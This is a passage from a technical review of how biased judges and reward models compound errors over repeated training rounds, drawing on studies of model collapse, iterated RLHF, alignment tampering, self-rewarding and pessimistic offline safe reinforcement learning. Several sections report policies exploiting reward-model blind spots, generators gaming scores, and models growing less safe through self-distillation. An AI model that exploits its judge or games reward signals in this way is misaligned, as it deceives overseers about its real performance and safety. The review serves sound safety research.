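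They measured image quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID means the two are more alike. With a judge trained on all 60,000 real images, FID improved quickly and then levelled off. The best model reached 21.17 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all the real images. Without a judge, the images became much worse. Judges trained on fewer real images led to earlier plateaus or worse images.

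Results were less favourable on a second measure, the negative evidence lower bound (negative ELBO), which shows how well a generator accounts for real test images. Lower is again better. The score improved for roughly the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending at about 111 after 50 rounds, compared with 92.12 for a generator trained on all the real images. Generating more images per round made the early improvement faster, but the final score was about the same.

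FID kept improving while the negative ELBO got worse. Yi and colleagues explain that their judge rewards realistic appearance and tends to reject kinds of digit that are hard for the generator to produce. An engineer who looked only at FID, which is closer to what this judge rewards, would have missed the decline. The same could happen in safety training if the test measures something close to what the judge checks.

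The third experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, to summarise news articles over 15 rounds, each time keeping the 12.5% of generated summaries that shared the most words with the true summaries. Scores on test articles rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, they fluctuated around their starting value. The result shows that repeated filtering can help with language, but it does not test the effect of a biased judge, because the judge had access to the true summaries and the test used the same measure of word overlap.

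When Yi and colleagues trained the first image generator on all 60,000 real digits, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved FID, because the judge had no additional information. A safety critic trained on the same log as the policy may also have no additional information, which would limit how much improvement to expect.

### What a fixed judge does to rare cases

Accumulating data keeps random errors bounded, but it doesn't protect against a judge that pushes every round in the same direction. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' analysis of linear regression helps explain why. Suppose each round of generated data would, on its own, shift the model by b. With accumulation, round i shifts it by only b/i, so the total by the nth model is

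$$b\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The total shift has no upper limit, unlike the sum of 1/i², but it grows slowly. By the hundredth model it is about 4.2b, compared with 99b if each round replaces the data.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a judge that keeps the generated examples closest to a fixed target. Even when all the earlier data stays in the pool, the model's average output converges to the target and the variety of its outputs shrinks to zero. Variety falls quickly at first, then more slowly.

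Qiao and colleagues considered hospitals and banks that can't share their records. Each institution's judge is trained only on its own cases and tends to reject unfamiliar ones, even if they are common elsewhere. In the warehouse, a judge trained at a site without glass doors might discard generated glass-door episodes as unrealistic, leaving the next critic with no examples of the danger. Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss of variety by building a shared reference from several institutions without exchanging raw data.

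A judge can also make a dangerous case more common by rating it too highly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated selection by a fixed reward eventually leaves only the highest-reward outputs that the original model could produce.

Suppose 1% of generated trips involve a glass-door collision. The judge rates these trips as fast and cheap, so it accepts all of them but only half of the others. If each new model reproduces the mix of trips it trained on, the ratio of collisions to other trips doubles each round. Collisions make up 24% of trips after five rounds and 91% after ten.

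Selecting with several different rewards can prevent some of this narrowing. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, this leads to a stable mix of the outputs that each reward favours.

Some safety training for language models already relies on a fixed judge. *STAR-S* (2026) describes a method that trains a model over three rounds to reason about safety rules. In each round, the model generates 5,000 new examples from a safety dataset and 1,000 from a general one, and the same safety classifier, WildGuard, filters them. If the judge were biased, good results after three rounds would not show what happens in later rounds. In the one-dimensional example, the error is still falling at round 3.

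*ThinkSafe* (2026) filters a model's own safety data only once. The paper acknowledges that the classifier used as the filter limits the quality of the result, and it suggests repeated self-training as future work.

### Evidence that repetition often changes nothing

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that a model's tendencies usually don't grow when it trains on its own outputs, though the results above might suggest otherwise. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

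Roe and colleagues first trained language models to show one of seven traits, including flattery, hopelessness, superstitious optimism and "bliss", a mystical and emotional style. One trait, which they called misalignment, came from examples of risky financial advice. They then trained each new model on the previous one's outputs. Another language model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, but its scores did not affect the training. A run counted as amplification if, in round 4 or later, the score was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's score.

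When models trained on chat responses, the trait usually faded or stayed about the same, in some cases for 20 rounds. In a second experiment, models generated free-form documents for their successors to train on. Only 12 of these 270 runs amplified the trait, and just two of those involved misalignment.

The few cases of amplification were also fragile. In one chat experiment, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but faded with 26. Roe and colleagues repeated several amplifying chat set-ups with new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that reused the original first model, but in only one of 170 runs that retrained it. Strong amplification also usually made the text incoherent. For example, one of the most "lucky" models answered mostly in emojis.

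This is consistent with Yi and colleagues' theory. Without a judge, nothing in their loop systematically pushes the model in any direction. Each new model copies the last one with some random error, which can weaken a trait but doesn't reliably strengthen it.

Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response in a pair over the other, gave a different result. In their main version, Roe and colleagues took the preferred response from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model, to imitate users who consistently like newer outputs. This rule works like a fixed judge because it pushes the model away from the original in every round.

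When each round continued from the previous model, preference training reliably amplified some traits. The effect was strong for bliss and superstitious optimism, moderate for misanthropy and very small for misalignment. Most of these models remained fairly coherent, although their sentences often became much shorter. Superstitious optimism also grew when the rejected responses came from the model two rounds earlier.

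Restarting from the original model in each round mostly prevented amplification. The one exception was a run by Roe and colleagues that used a large dataset and a learning rate that did not decrease during training, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second round. Continuing from the previous model was not enough by itself to cause amplification, since a test that trained models on documents without restarts produced no significant cases. Amplification seems to depend on combining a consistent preference with continued training.

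This is good evidence that repetition doesn't always make things worse. But Roe and colleagues used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, and they measured visible habits of speech and advice. A safety critic that underestimates one rare danger could behave differently, especially if it also filters the data.

Other studies found that safety can decline even when the training examples look harmless. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes models that gradually become less safe as they learn from successive versions of themselves. When the original model remained the teacher throughout, the rate of compliance with unsafe requests did not rise, which fits Roe and colleagues' finding about restarts. According to the paper, standard tests of general ability may not reveal the decline.

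*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined a coding model that became less safe as it trained on problems and solutions it had generated itself. The researchers inspected this data and concluded that bad examples were probably not the cause. A judge that checks examples one at a time might therefore accept them all, and the model would still become less safe.

### How a reward for one style spread

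OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a feedback loop in widely used models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, and the increase continued in later models. The case shows how a small bias in a reward can spread, although it involved a harmless habit of style rather than estimates of danger.

OpenAI traced the habit to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". A reward meant to encourage the personality's playful style also favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

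OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was active, but during training creature words also became more common when that personality was inactive, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made creature words more frequent, some outputs became examples for later training, and those examples made the words more frequent still. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than its predecessor did.

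OpenAI did not report an experiment that measured how much of the increase came from reused outputs. Some of it may have come directly from the reward, if the model applied what it learned in one personality to the others.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause. For Codex, its coding tool, the company instructed the model never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

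Users and employees noticed the problem because the words were strange, and engineers could then search for those words. A critic that underestimates glass-door collisions would be harder to catch. Its wrong labels would be ordinary low numbers, and a search for trips with low labels would mostly return safe trips.

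## Does retraining the judge each round help or harm?

A fixed judge makes the same errors every round. Whether retraining it helps depends largely on where the new labels come from. The judge gains information from outside the loop if people check the latest policy's outputs, but not if the labels come from the judge itself or the policy. The relevant experiments use text, code, simulated tasks and video, and none of them measures a safety cost.

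### Retraining on new true labels

Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to score the preferred one higher, and the chatbot, called the policy, trains to earn high scores. As the policy changes, it produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from. The policy's scores can then keep rising while the true quality of its responses falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. Iterated RLHF is meant to prevent this. Developers collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model on them and train the policy again.

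In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this process. In place of a human, a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. A 70-million-parameter reward model learned from those comparisons, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained on its scores. The researchers treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so they could see when the small reward model's scores stopped matching them.

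In the first round, policies that moved far from their starting point ended with negative gold scores. By the fourth round, policies that moved just as far still had positive scores, and the gap between the two models' average scores had narrowed. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained under every design. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores instead of the averages, they found that the mismatch grew again within each round once the policy had moved far enough.

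Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Much of the advantage probably came from having more data, because by the fourth round this pool was four times as large as one round's data. A reward model trained on a constant-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better than one trained on the newest comparisons alone.

The policy's starting point also mattered. Restarting from the same initial model in every round was the most robust choice, as it was in the trait experiments. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, because its outputs had become too uniform for further training to help, even with a better judge. Starting from a blend of old and new policies gave steady improvement on average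 but didn't rescue the worst runs.

The gold model supplied both the labels and the final test, so the test could not have revealed the gold model's own consistent errors. Human reviewers also have blind spots, and retraining the judge on their labels would pass those on.

### How the policy's outputs shape the labels

A judge can learn the wrong preference from accurate labels if the outputs being compared have a systematic flaw. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, point out that both responses in a comparison come from the policy, and that the label records which one is better but not why. If the better responses also tend to share an unwanted feature, the reward model may learn to favour that feature. Despite the name, alignment tampering doesn't require the policy to intend it.

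To demonstrate this, Hahm and colleagues trained a language model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either good answers that kept mentioning AI or unhelpful, harmful answers that didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and they trained a reward model on the best and worst answers to each prompt. Twenty human reviewers made the same kind of judgement on 1,000 prompts.

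| Answer that mentioned AI | GPT-4.1's choices | Human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred one | 41.2% | 36.1% |
| Only the rejected one | 0.1% | 1.3% |

Given two similar answers, only one of which contained the word "AI", GPT-4.1 chose the one without it 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings scored the answer with "AI" higher in 77% of similar pairs. Training the policy on that reward model raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to 100%.

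Unbiased judges didn't prevent the effect. Hahm and colleagues used four outside reward models, none of which favoured the word "AI", to pick the best of several answers from the original policy. The more answers the models chose from, the more often the winner mentioned AI, because answers that mentioned it really were better. When the researchers made answers with and without the word equally good, the effect disappeared.

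They then tested whether repeated retraining would remove the bias. In each new round, they collected rankings of the best policy's answers to 2,560 new prompts, added these to the earlier rankings, retrained the reward model and restarted the policy from the initial model. In the second and third rounds, mentions of AI rose about as fast during training as they had in the first. The increase was slower in the fourth round and largely suppressed in the fifth.

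The bias was corrected only after nearly every answer from the best policies mentioned AI. Most new comparisons were therefore between two answers that both mentioned it. Such pairs can't teach a preference for the word, and they diluted the older pairs that had taught it. Answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, because the good answers were the ones that mentioned AI.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. It could arise in a warehouse, though. Suppose staff compare short clips of the robot and choose the better driving. Trips through the aisle with the glass doors look faster and smoother, and most clips end before any impact, so staff would prefer these trips and the judge would learn to favour the aisle. The judge would stop learning this preference from the comparisons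 once nearly every trip used the aisle, but by then the robot would be hitting doors more often than ever. Recording whether each trip ended in an impact would be safer, because that label doesn't depend on which other trip staff saw beside it.

### Why retraining can reinforce an error

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe iterated training as a game. The policy moves first by producing outputs, and the reward model responds by fitting them. Standard training treats the current reward model as fixed, so it ignores how today's outputs will change tomorrow's scores. Gauthier and colleagues derive the reward that a far-sighted policy would maximise instead. For a reward model that learns by reducing its squared error, it works out as

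$$\tilde r(y) = r(y) - k(y)\,\big(r(y)-U(y)\big)$$

Here r is the current score of output y, U is its true value, and k is how strongly learning from this one output would shift the scores of the policy's outputs in general. Suppose the reward model scores an output at 8, its true value is 3, and k is 0.4. A far-sighted policy would value the output at 6, while standard training values it at 8 and leads the policy to produce more outputs like it.

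Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse. The policy exploits the judge's blind spots, and retraining the judge on those outputs reinforces the blind spots. In their small-scale tests, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values. They propose adding a penalty to policy training that approximates the missing term. The penalty prevented collapse in controlled simulations and in a one-billion-parameter language model.

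A judge that is too simple can stay wrong even with perfect labels. Suppose a cost model's camera images are too coarse to show whether a glass door is open. The door is open on nine trips in ten, and those trips have a cost of 0. On the tenth it is closed, and the trip ends in a collision with a cost of 10. The estimate with the smallest squared error is 1 for every trip, including the collision, and more labels of the same kind would not change it.

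### Models that grade themselves

Some methods use no outside labels. In self-rewarding training, a language model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself, and trains to prefer the higher-scoring ones. The updated model then writes and scores the answers in the next round.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. A penalty with weight λ keeps each new model π close to the previous one. If the training were exact, each round would change the probabilities to

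$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\lambda}$$

Each round makes the critic more confident in the label it already favors. Suppose λ is 1 and a self-grading critic starts with a 60% probability on the wrong label for a glass-door collision, "within budget". Over three rounds, that probability rises to 69%, 84% and 96%. If it had started at 40%, it would have fallen to 4% after three rounds.

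The main theorem concerns how often the model remains unsure after T rounds. With high probability, the share of prompts on which its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most roughly

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+q^{(T-1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right),\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

Here n is the number of examples per round, and κ₀ measures how unsure the initial model was. If the initial model's top answer always had a probability of 25%, κ₀ would equal 4. The symbol c is the smallest probability of any top answer in any round, and γ is the smallest gap between the log-probabilities of the top answer and the runner-up.

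The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the initial model's low confidence soon stops mattering. But Fu and colleagues prove that if κ₀ is about as large as n, a single update can fail to produce a confident model in a fixed share of cases, whatever algorithm it uses. The guarantee for many rounds requires that the network can represent the ideal updated model, that c and γ stay above zero throughout, and that n is large enough to make the limit small.

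The formula does not refer to the correct answer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to match outside preferences, but they also describe the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its biases. The theorem supports this second claim only if the flaw is a lack of confidence. A critic that was wrongly certain that every glass-door collision was within budget would fully satisfy the guarantee.

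Self-rewarding can still help when a model's most likely answers are mostly right. Majority-vote training, for example, helped in mathematics before it collapsed. Grading answers in words might also catch some mistakes if a model is better at checking answers than at producing them, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

### Drift with true labels

Training one model to act and to judge can cause problems even when the labels are correct. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, trained a three-billion-parameter coding model on 311 short Python problems. One version learned only from running its programs against tests. A second version also learned to pick the better of two programs and to repair failed programs. The test results determined which programs counted as correct. Writing, judging and repairing used the same trainable weights, about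 1% of the model.

The table compares the two versions after five rounds. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems that the model never trained on. KL divergence measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model.

| Measure | Original model | Tests only | Tests, judging and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, solved on one attempt | 79.6% | 79.6% | 77.1% |
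| Training problems, solved on one attempt | – | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| Average length in tokens | – | about 180 | 95 |

The second version had drifted about 34 times as far. In a sixth round, its success on the training problems rose to 69.6%, but its HumanEval score stayed below the original model's. Batjargal and Tomuro blame the shared weights, because choosing between two programs takes one token and writing a program takes many.

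The HumanEval score was lower by about four problems in a single training run, so the difference could be due to chance. The drift is much clearer, but the second version also received extra training updates, which may explain part of it. The model's own judgements never set the reward, so this was not a test of self-grading. The result does show that a model can drift far during joint training without getting better at new problems.

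### The case against freezing the judge

A frozen judge can't drift with the policy, but it may become less useful as the policy's mistakes change. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, studied agents that shop on a simulated website, do household tasks, run science experiments and search for answers. Their method, ECHO, uses a critic that writes advice. The agent makes an attempt, an outside scorer rates it, the critic explains what went wrong, and the agent tries again. The critic's reward for the improvement is

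$$r_c = \ln\frac{1-s_{\text{before}}+0.1}{1-s_{\text{after}}+0.1}$$

where the scores s run from 0 to 1. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns the critic more than five times as much as raising it from 0.10 to 0.15. This encourages it to find the small faults that remain once the agent is doing well.

Li and colleagues grouped the agents' failures by cause at early, middle and late stages of training. The most common causes changed substantially on the shopping and search tasks but less on the other two, where some failures persisted throughout. The researchers then froze the critic and repeated the training. These are the results for the smaller of their two models.

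| Task | No critic | Frozen critic | Critic trained with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Search | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

Based on these scores, freezing the critic lowered performance by an average of 8.3 points, although the paper reports 9.25. The larger model's score fell by 6.0 points. On the science experiments, both models did worse with a frozen critic than with none.

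Some of this loss may have a simpler explanation than stale advice, since the frozen critic appears to have had no training on these tasks and may have given weaker advice from the start. The shopping results fit the staleness explanation better, because the frozen critic looked strong early in training and fell behind later. The outside scorer stayed the same in both versions, so ECHO supports updating a critic against an outside scorer. The researchers warn that errors in that scorer would mislead both the critic and the policy.

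A frozen judge can also fail much faster than this. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator against a reward model that scores unfinished videos in the generator's internal format. With the reward model frozen, the average score it gave rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 updates, while a standard measure of motion fell from 68 to 28 and image quality declined. Halfway through, the reward model was already scoring generated videos above real ones. In a run without a term that tied the generator to real data, the videos collapsed within 100 updates.

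Retraining the reward model alongside the generator did not solve the problem by itself. The motion score first rose to between 84 and 90, depending on the learning rate, then fell to between 17 and 19. The generator had learned to make nearly still videos, which score well on measures of consistency between frames.

Su and colleagues' full method, CoRe, also retrains the reward model, using the generator's latest videos and pairs of real videos in which one is labelled as better. It differs from the version that collapsed mainly in how it trains the generator. The collapsed version pushed every video towards a score of 0.9 and never stopped, because it never reached that score. CoRe stops pushing once a generated video scores as high as a matching real one, which happened in 44% of updates in one analysis. It also keeps the internal features of generated videos close to those of real ones.

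With these changes, the motion score stayed above 80, though the generator trained for only about 100 further updates from a shared starting point. The result suggests that retraining a judge works better if the policy also has less incentive to exploit it.

### A frozen judge that stayed calibrated

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, describe a frozen judge that held up well. It estimates the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Such a judge is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% really are correct. The researchers adjusted the judge's raw probability p to

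$$r = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(p)+b\big)$$

where logit turns a probability into log-odds and σ turns it back. They chose a and b using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then left the judge unchanged while a new policy trained for 100 steps.

The policy's accuracy on test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the true answers gave 76.9%, and training with random rewards gave 72.8%. Over 25,600 answers produced during training, the judge's average calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same language model. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit it.

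The same judge was overconfident when the policy trained only on problems that the original model mostly failed. It gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. Its confidence was also unreliable on code, where only 74% of the answers it scored above 0.9 were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, which built the judge. They did only one training run with each reward.

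A low average calibration error, like a high average accuracy, can hide a judge's failure on a rare kind of episode. If the judge confidently missed all 10 glass-door collisions in 1,000 episodes, its average calibration error would rise by only about 0.01.

### What reconciles these results

Two quantities explain much of the disagreement. One is how much the policy's training increases the effect of a judge's error in each round, and the other is how much of that error new true labels remove. A simple constructed model combines them:

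$$b_{k+1} = (1-a)\,g\,b_k$$

Here b is the size of the bias in round k, a is the share of labels that are fresh and true, and g is the growth caused by selection. The model assumes that true labels are spread evenly over the blind spot and fully correct the cases they cover. The bias shrinks only if

$$a > 1-\frac{1}{g}$$

If g is 1.2, a has to exceed one-sixth. Suppose the warehouse critic wrongly accepts 10 glass-door collisions per 1,000 episodes at the start.

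| Share of fresh true labels | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0 | 17.3 | 61.9 |
| 5% | 11.4 | 14.8 | 37.1 |
| 25% | 9.0 | 7.3 | 3.5 |

After ten rounds, the bias is 3.7 times its original size with 5% true labels and 0.35 times with 25%. After three rounds, the difference is much smaller, and in a sample of 1,000 episodes it could easily be due to chance. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and Hahm and colleagues five, so neither experiment could have reliably ruled out slow growth in a rare error.

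We can read the experiments as changing g, a or both. In Wolf and colleagues' study, new comparisons supplied true labels and restarting the policy limited growth. CoRe also reduced growth by limiting the generator, which may be why it stayed stable when simply retraining the reward model didn't. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge received no new labels, but g may have stayed close to 1 because the training run was short and the judge was about 15 times the size of the policy. Self-rewarding sets a to zero, so any blind spot that selection favours will grow.

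Alignment tampering shows that counting true labels can overstate the effective value of *a*. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, every comparison came from outside the reward model, but many in the early rounds strengthened the bias. Even labels that do no harm may miss the blind spot. If staff check 25% of the warehouse episodes but notice only one in five glass-door impacts, the effective value of *a* for those collisions is 5%, and the bias grows.

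## Does pessimism stop the errors from growing?

True labels can shrink a blind spot, but they are expensive. Pessimism is a safeguard that needs no new labels. Where the data contain little evidence about an action, a pessimistic method assumes a low reward or a high cost, so the policy is less likely to learn to exploit the gap. This helps with errors caused by missing data, but it helps much less when a danger appears often in the data with the wrong label, which relabelling can cause.

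### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CQL, the method that later trained QDT's critic. In its basic form, the critic Q minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The first term is the critic's average estimate for the actions the policy π would choose in the logged states, and minimising it pushes those estimates down. The second is the average for the actions in the log D, and because it is subtracted, training pushes those estimates up. The last term is the ordinary training error, where y is the bootstrapped target. The weight α sets how strong the pessimism is.

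If the critic can store a separate estimate for every state and action, the minimum is

$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where β is the share of logged cases in that state that took the action. Suppose α is 0.5 and the warehouse robot took a shortcut on 5% of logged trips, but the new policy would take it on 50%. The formula lowers the shortcut's estimate by 4.5. It raises the estimate for the usual route by about 0.2, because the policy would take that route less often than the log did.

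Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the estimated value of each logged state, averaged over the policy's actions, is with high probability no higher than the true value. The estimate for a single action can still be too high, especially if the action is common in the log. Removing the second term gives a lower bound for every action, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, warns that this version tends to underestimate values too much.

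CQL did especially well on logs that mixed several policies. On three simulated robots with a mixture of random and expert data, it scored 92.5, 91.1 and 110.5, while the best other method on each scored 53.0, 2.7 and 11.1. Kumar and colleagues also compared estimated and actual returns on three tasks. CQL underestimated the returns, while the other methods tended to overestimate them.

The proof assumes that logged rewards differ from true rewards only by sampling noise, which averages out as data accumulate. A critic's labelling errors may not average out. If the labels are wrong, CQL gives a lower bound on the total of the wrong labels.

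Relabelling also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The α needed for the proof is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so with 100 times as many examples, the proof requires only one-tenth as much pessimism. If a critic has labelled all those examples with the same mistake, they provide no new information about the danger.

### Pessimistic cost critics

Reversing the signs of CQL's first two terms would make a cost critic pessimistic. In the warehouse example, this raises the shortcut's estimated cost by 4.5. If the original estimate was 1, the new one would be 5.5, which is over the budget of 5.

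Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), from 2022, was an early method for costs. Tao and colleagues say it treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe and learns its policy from safe ones.

Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) take a different approach in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Many critics can fit a limited log about equally well. From these, their method, WSAC, picks a reward critic that makes the current policy look bad compared with the logged behaviour, and a cost critic that makes it look dangerous. It then trains the policy against both and repeats the process. Wei and colleagues call this cost critic "maximally optimistic", by which they mean that its cost estimates are high.

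With unlimited data and critics able to represent the true values, the result satisfies

$$\max(J_c(\hat\pi),0)\ \le\ \max(J_c(\mu),0)+\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

Here J_c is a policy's average cost, measured so that anything above 0 breaks the limit. The learned policy is π̂, the policy that produced the log is μ, and λ is the weight on safety. π̂ also earns at least as much reward as μ. With limited data, the guarantee includes an error term that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The guarantee requires the log to cover only the comparison policy, whereas earlier guarantees for offline safe learning required it to cover every policy, including the dangerous ones.

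But this guarantees safety only relative to the logged behaviour. If the drivers who produced the log broke the limit, the new policy can break it by as much and still satisfy the guarantee. The proof also assumes that the logged costs are correct.

Tao and colleagues' method, FASP, makes both critics pessimistic about specific examples. It first scores each logged action by the highest discounted cost in the steps that follow. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, an action counts as unsafe if a violation with a cost of 1 follows within 13 steps. A generative model then produces more unsafe actions, along with actions outside the range of the log. During training, FASP pushes the average cost estimate for these examples above one threshold and their average reward estimate below another.

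The table gives average results from the two papers. Costs below 1 are within the limit, and the tasks differ between the papers.

| Tests | Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSAC, four tasks | Imitating safe episodes | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| | CPQ | 0.43 | 1.63 |
| | WSAC | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| FASP, nine tasks | Imitating safe episodes | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| | CPQ | 0.16 | 2.70 |
| | FASP | 0.72 | 0.08 |

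(CPQ's reward of 0.43 is the average of its four task scores. The paper prints 0.36.)

WSAC and FASP stayed within the cost limit on every task. CPQ's results show that a pessimistic cost critic isn't enough by itself. In Tao and colleagues' tests, CPQ was safe on five of the nine tasks, but its cost on a hopping robot was 15 times the limit.

All these methods learned from true logged costs. If nobody recorded the impacts with glass doors, FASP's score for every step before such an impact would be 0, and nothing would lead its generative model to produce glass-door collisions as unsafe examples.

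### Giving unlabelled data the lowest reward

The labels can also be pessimistic. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) combined a small labelled dataset with a much larger unlabelled one. They gave every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, which they set to zero, instead of training a reward model to fill in the missing labels. They call their method unlabelled data sharing (UDS).

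The next table shows scores for a hopping robot and for a four-legged robot in two mazes. Each test used 10,000 labelled steps from an expert. "Selected data" means that UDS kept only the unlabelled steps to which a conservative critic gave high values compared with the labelled steps.

| Task and unlabelled data | No unlabelled data | Learned rewards | UDS | UDS, selected data | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
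| Hopper, random | 77.1 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 81.5 | 86.1 |
| Hopper, medium quality | 77.1 | 51.7 | 64.4 | 78.3 | 64.6 |
| Medium maze | 17.2 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| Large maze | 0.7 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 47.1 | 50.2 |

UDS beat learned rewards in all four tests, and in the medium maze it nearly matched true rewards. Yet in one analysis, more than half of its zero labels were wrong, because about 60% of the unlabelled data succeeded at the task.

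Yu and colleagues explain the result with a bound on the new policy's return J(π). In simplified form, it is

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi_D)-\underbrace{H\sum_{s,a}(d_D-d_\pi)\,\Delta r}_{\text{reward bias}}-\underbrace{O(H^2)\,\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}}_{\text{sampling error}}+\text{improvement}$$

J(π_D) is the average return of the behaviour in the combined data. H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). d_D and d_π are how often each state and action occurs in the data and under the new policy, and Δr is the true reward minus the average label. K measures how far the new policy departs from the data, and n is the number of examples of each state. The last term is the gain that offline training finds in the data.

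Reward bias grows in proportion to H, but sampling error grows with the square of H. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases H from 10 to 100, which can multiply the bias by 10 and the sampling error by 100. In long tasks, it can therefore be worth accepting wrong labels to get more data. The hopper tests added 100 unlabeled steps for every labeled one, which would cut the sampling error to about a tenth if the data covered the same states.

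The bias term also explains why learned rewards can do worse than zeros. Suppose H is 100 and an action with a true reward of 0.5 makes up 10% of the data but 40% of the new policy's behaviour. If its label is 0, the action contributes 100 × (0.10 − 0.40) × 0.5, or −15, to the bias, which improves the guarantee. If a reward model labels it 0.9, the contribution is +12, which weakens the guarantee. Training pushes a policy toward actions whose labels are too high, and UDS never sets a label too high.

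UDS also has clear failures. When the labelled hopper data were of medium quality and the unlabelled data were random, UDS scored 9.9, while training on the labelled data alone scored 28.7. Adding data selection to UDS raised its score to 33.2. On a door-closing task, policies trained with learned rewards succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 12% for UDS. In ORIL's sliding task, learned rewards did far better than a similar rule that gave a reward of 0 to everything outside the demonstrations. Lowest-reward labels seem most useful when the labelled data are too few or too narrow to train a good reward model.

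### The highest cost for unlabelled data

The safety counterpart would be to give every unlabelled step the highest possible cost. Yu and colleagues tested only rewards, so this is an inference, and only part of their argument carries over. If every label error overstates the cost, a policy can't exploit an action whose cost label is too low. Logging a 0 whenever nobody reported an incident creates errors that understate the cost.

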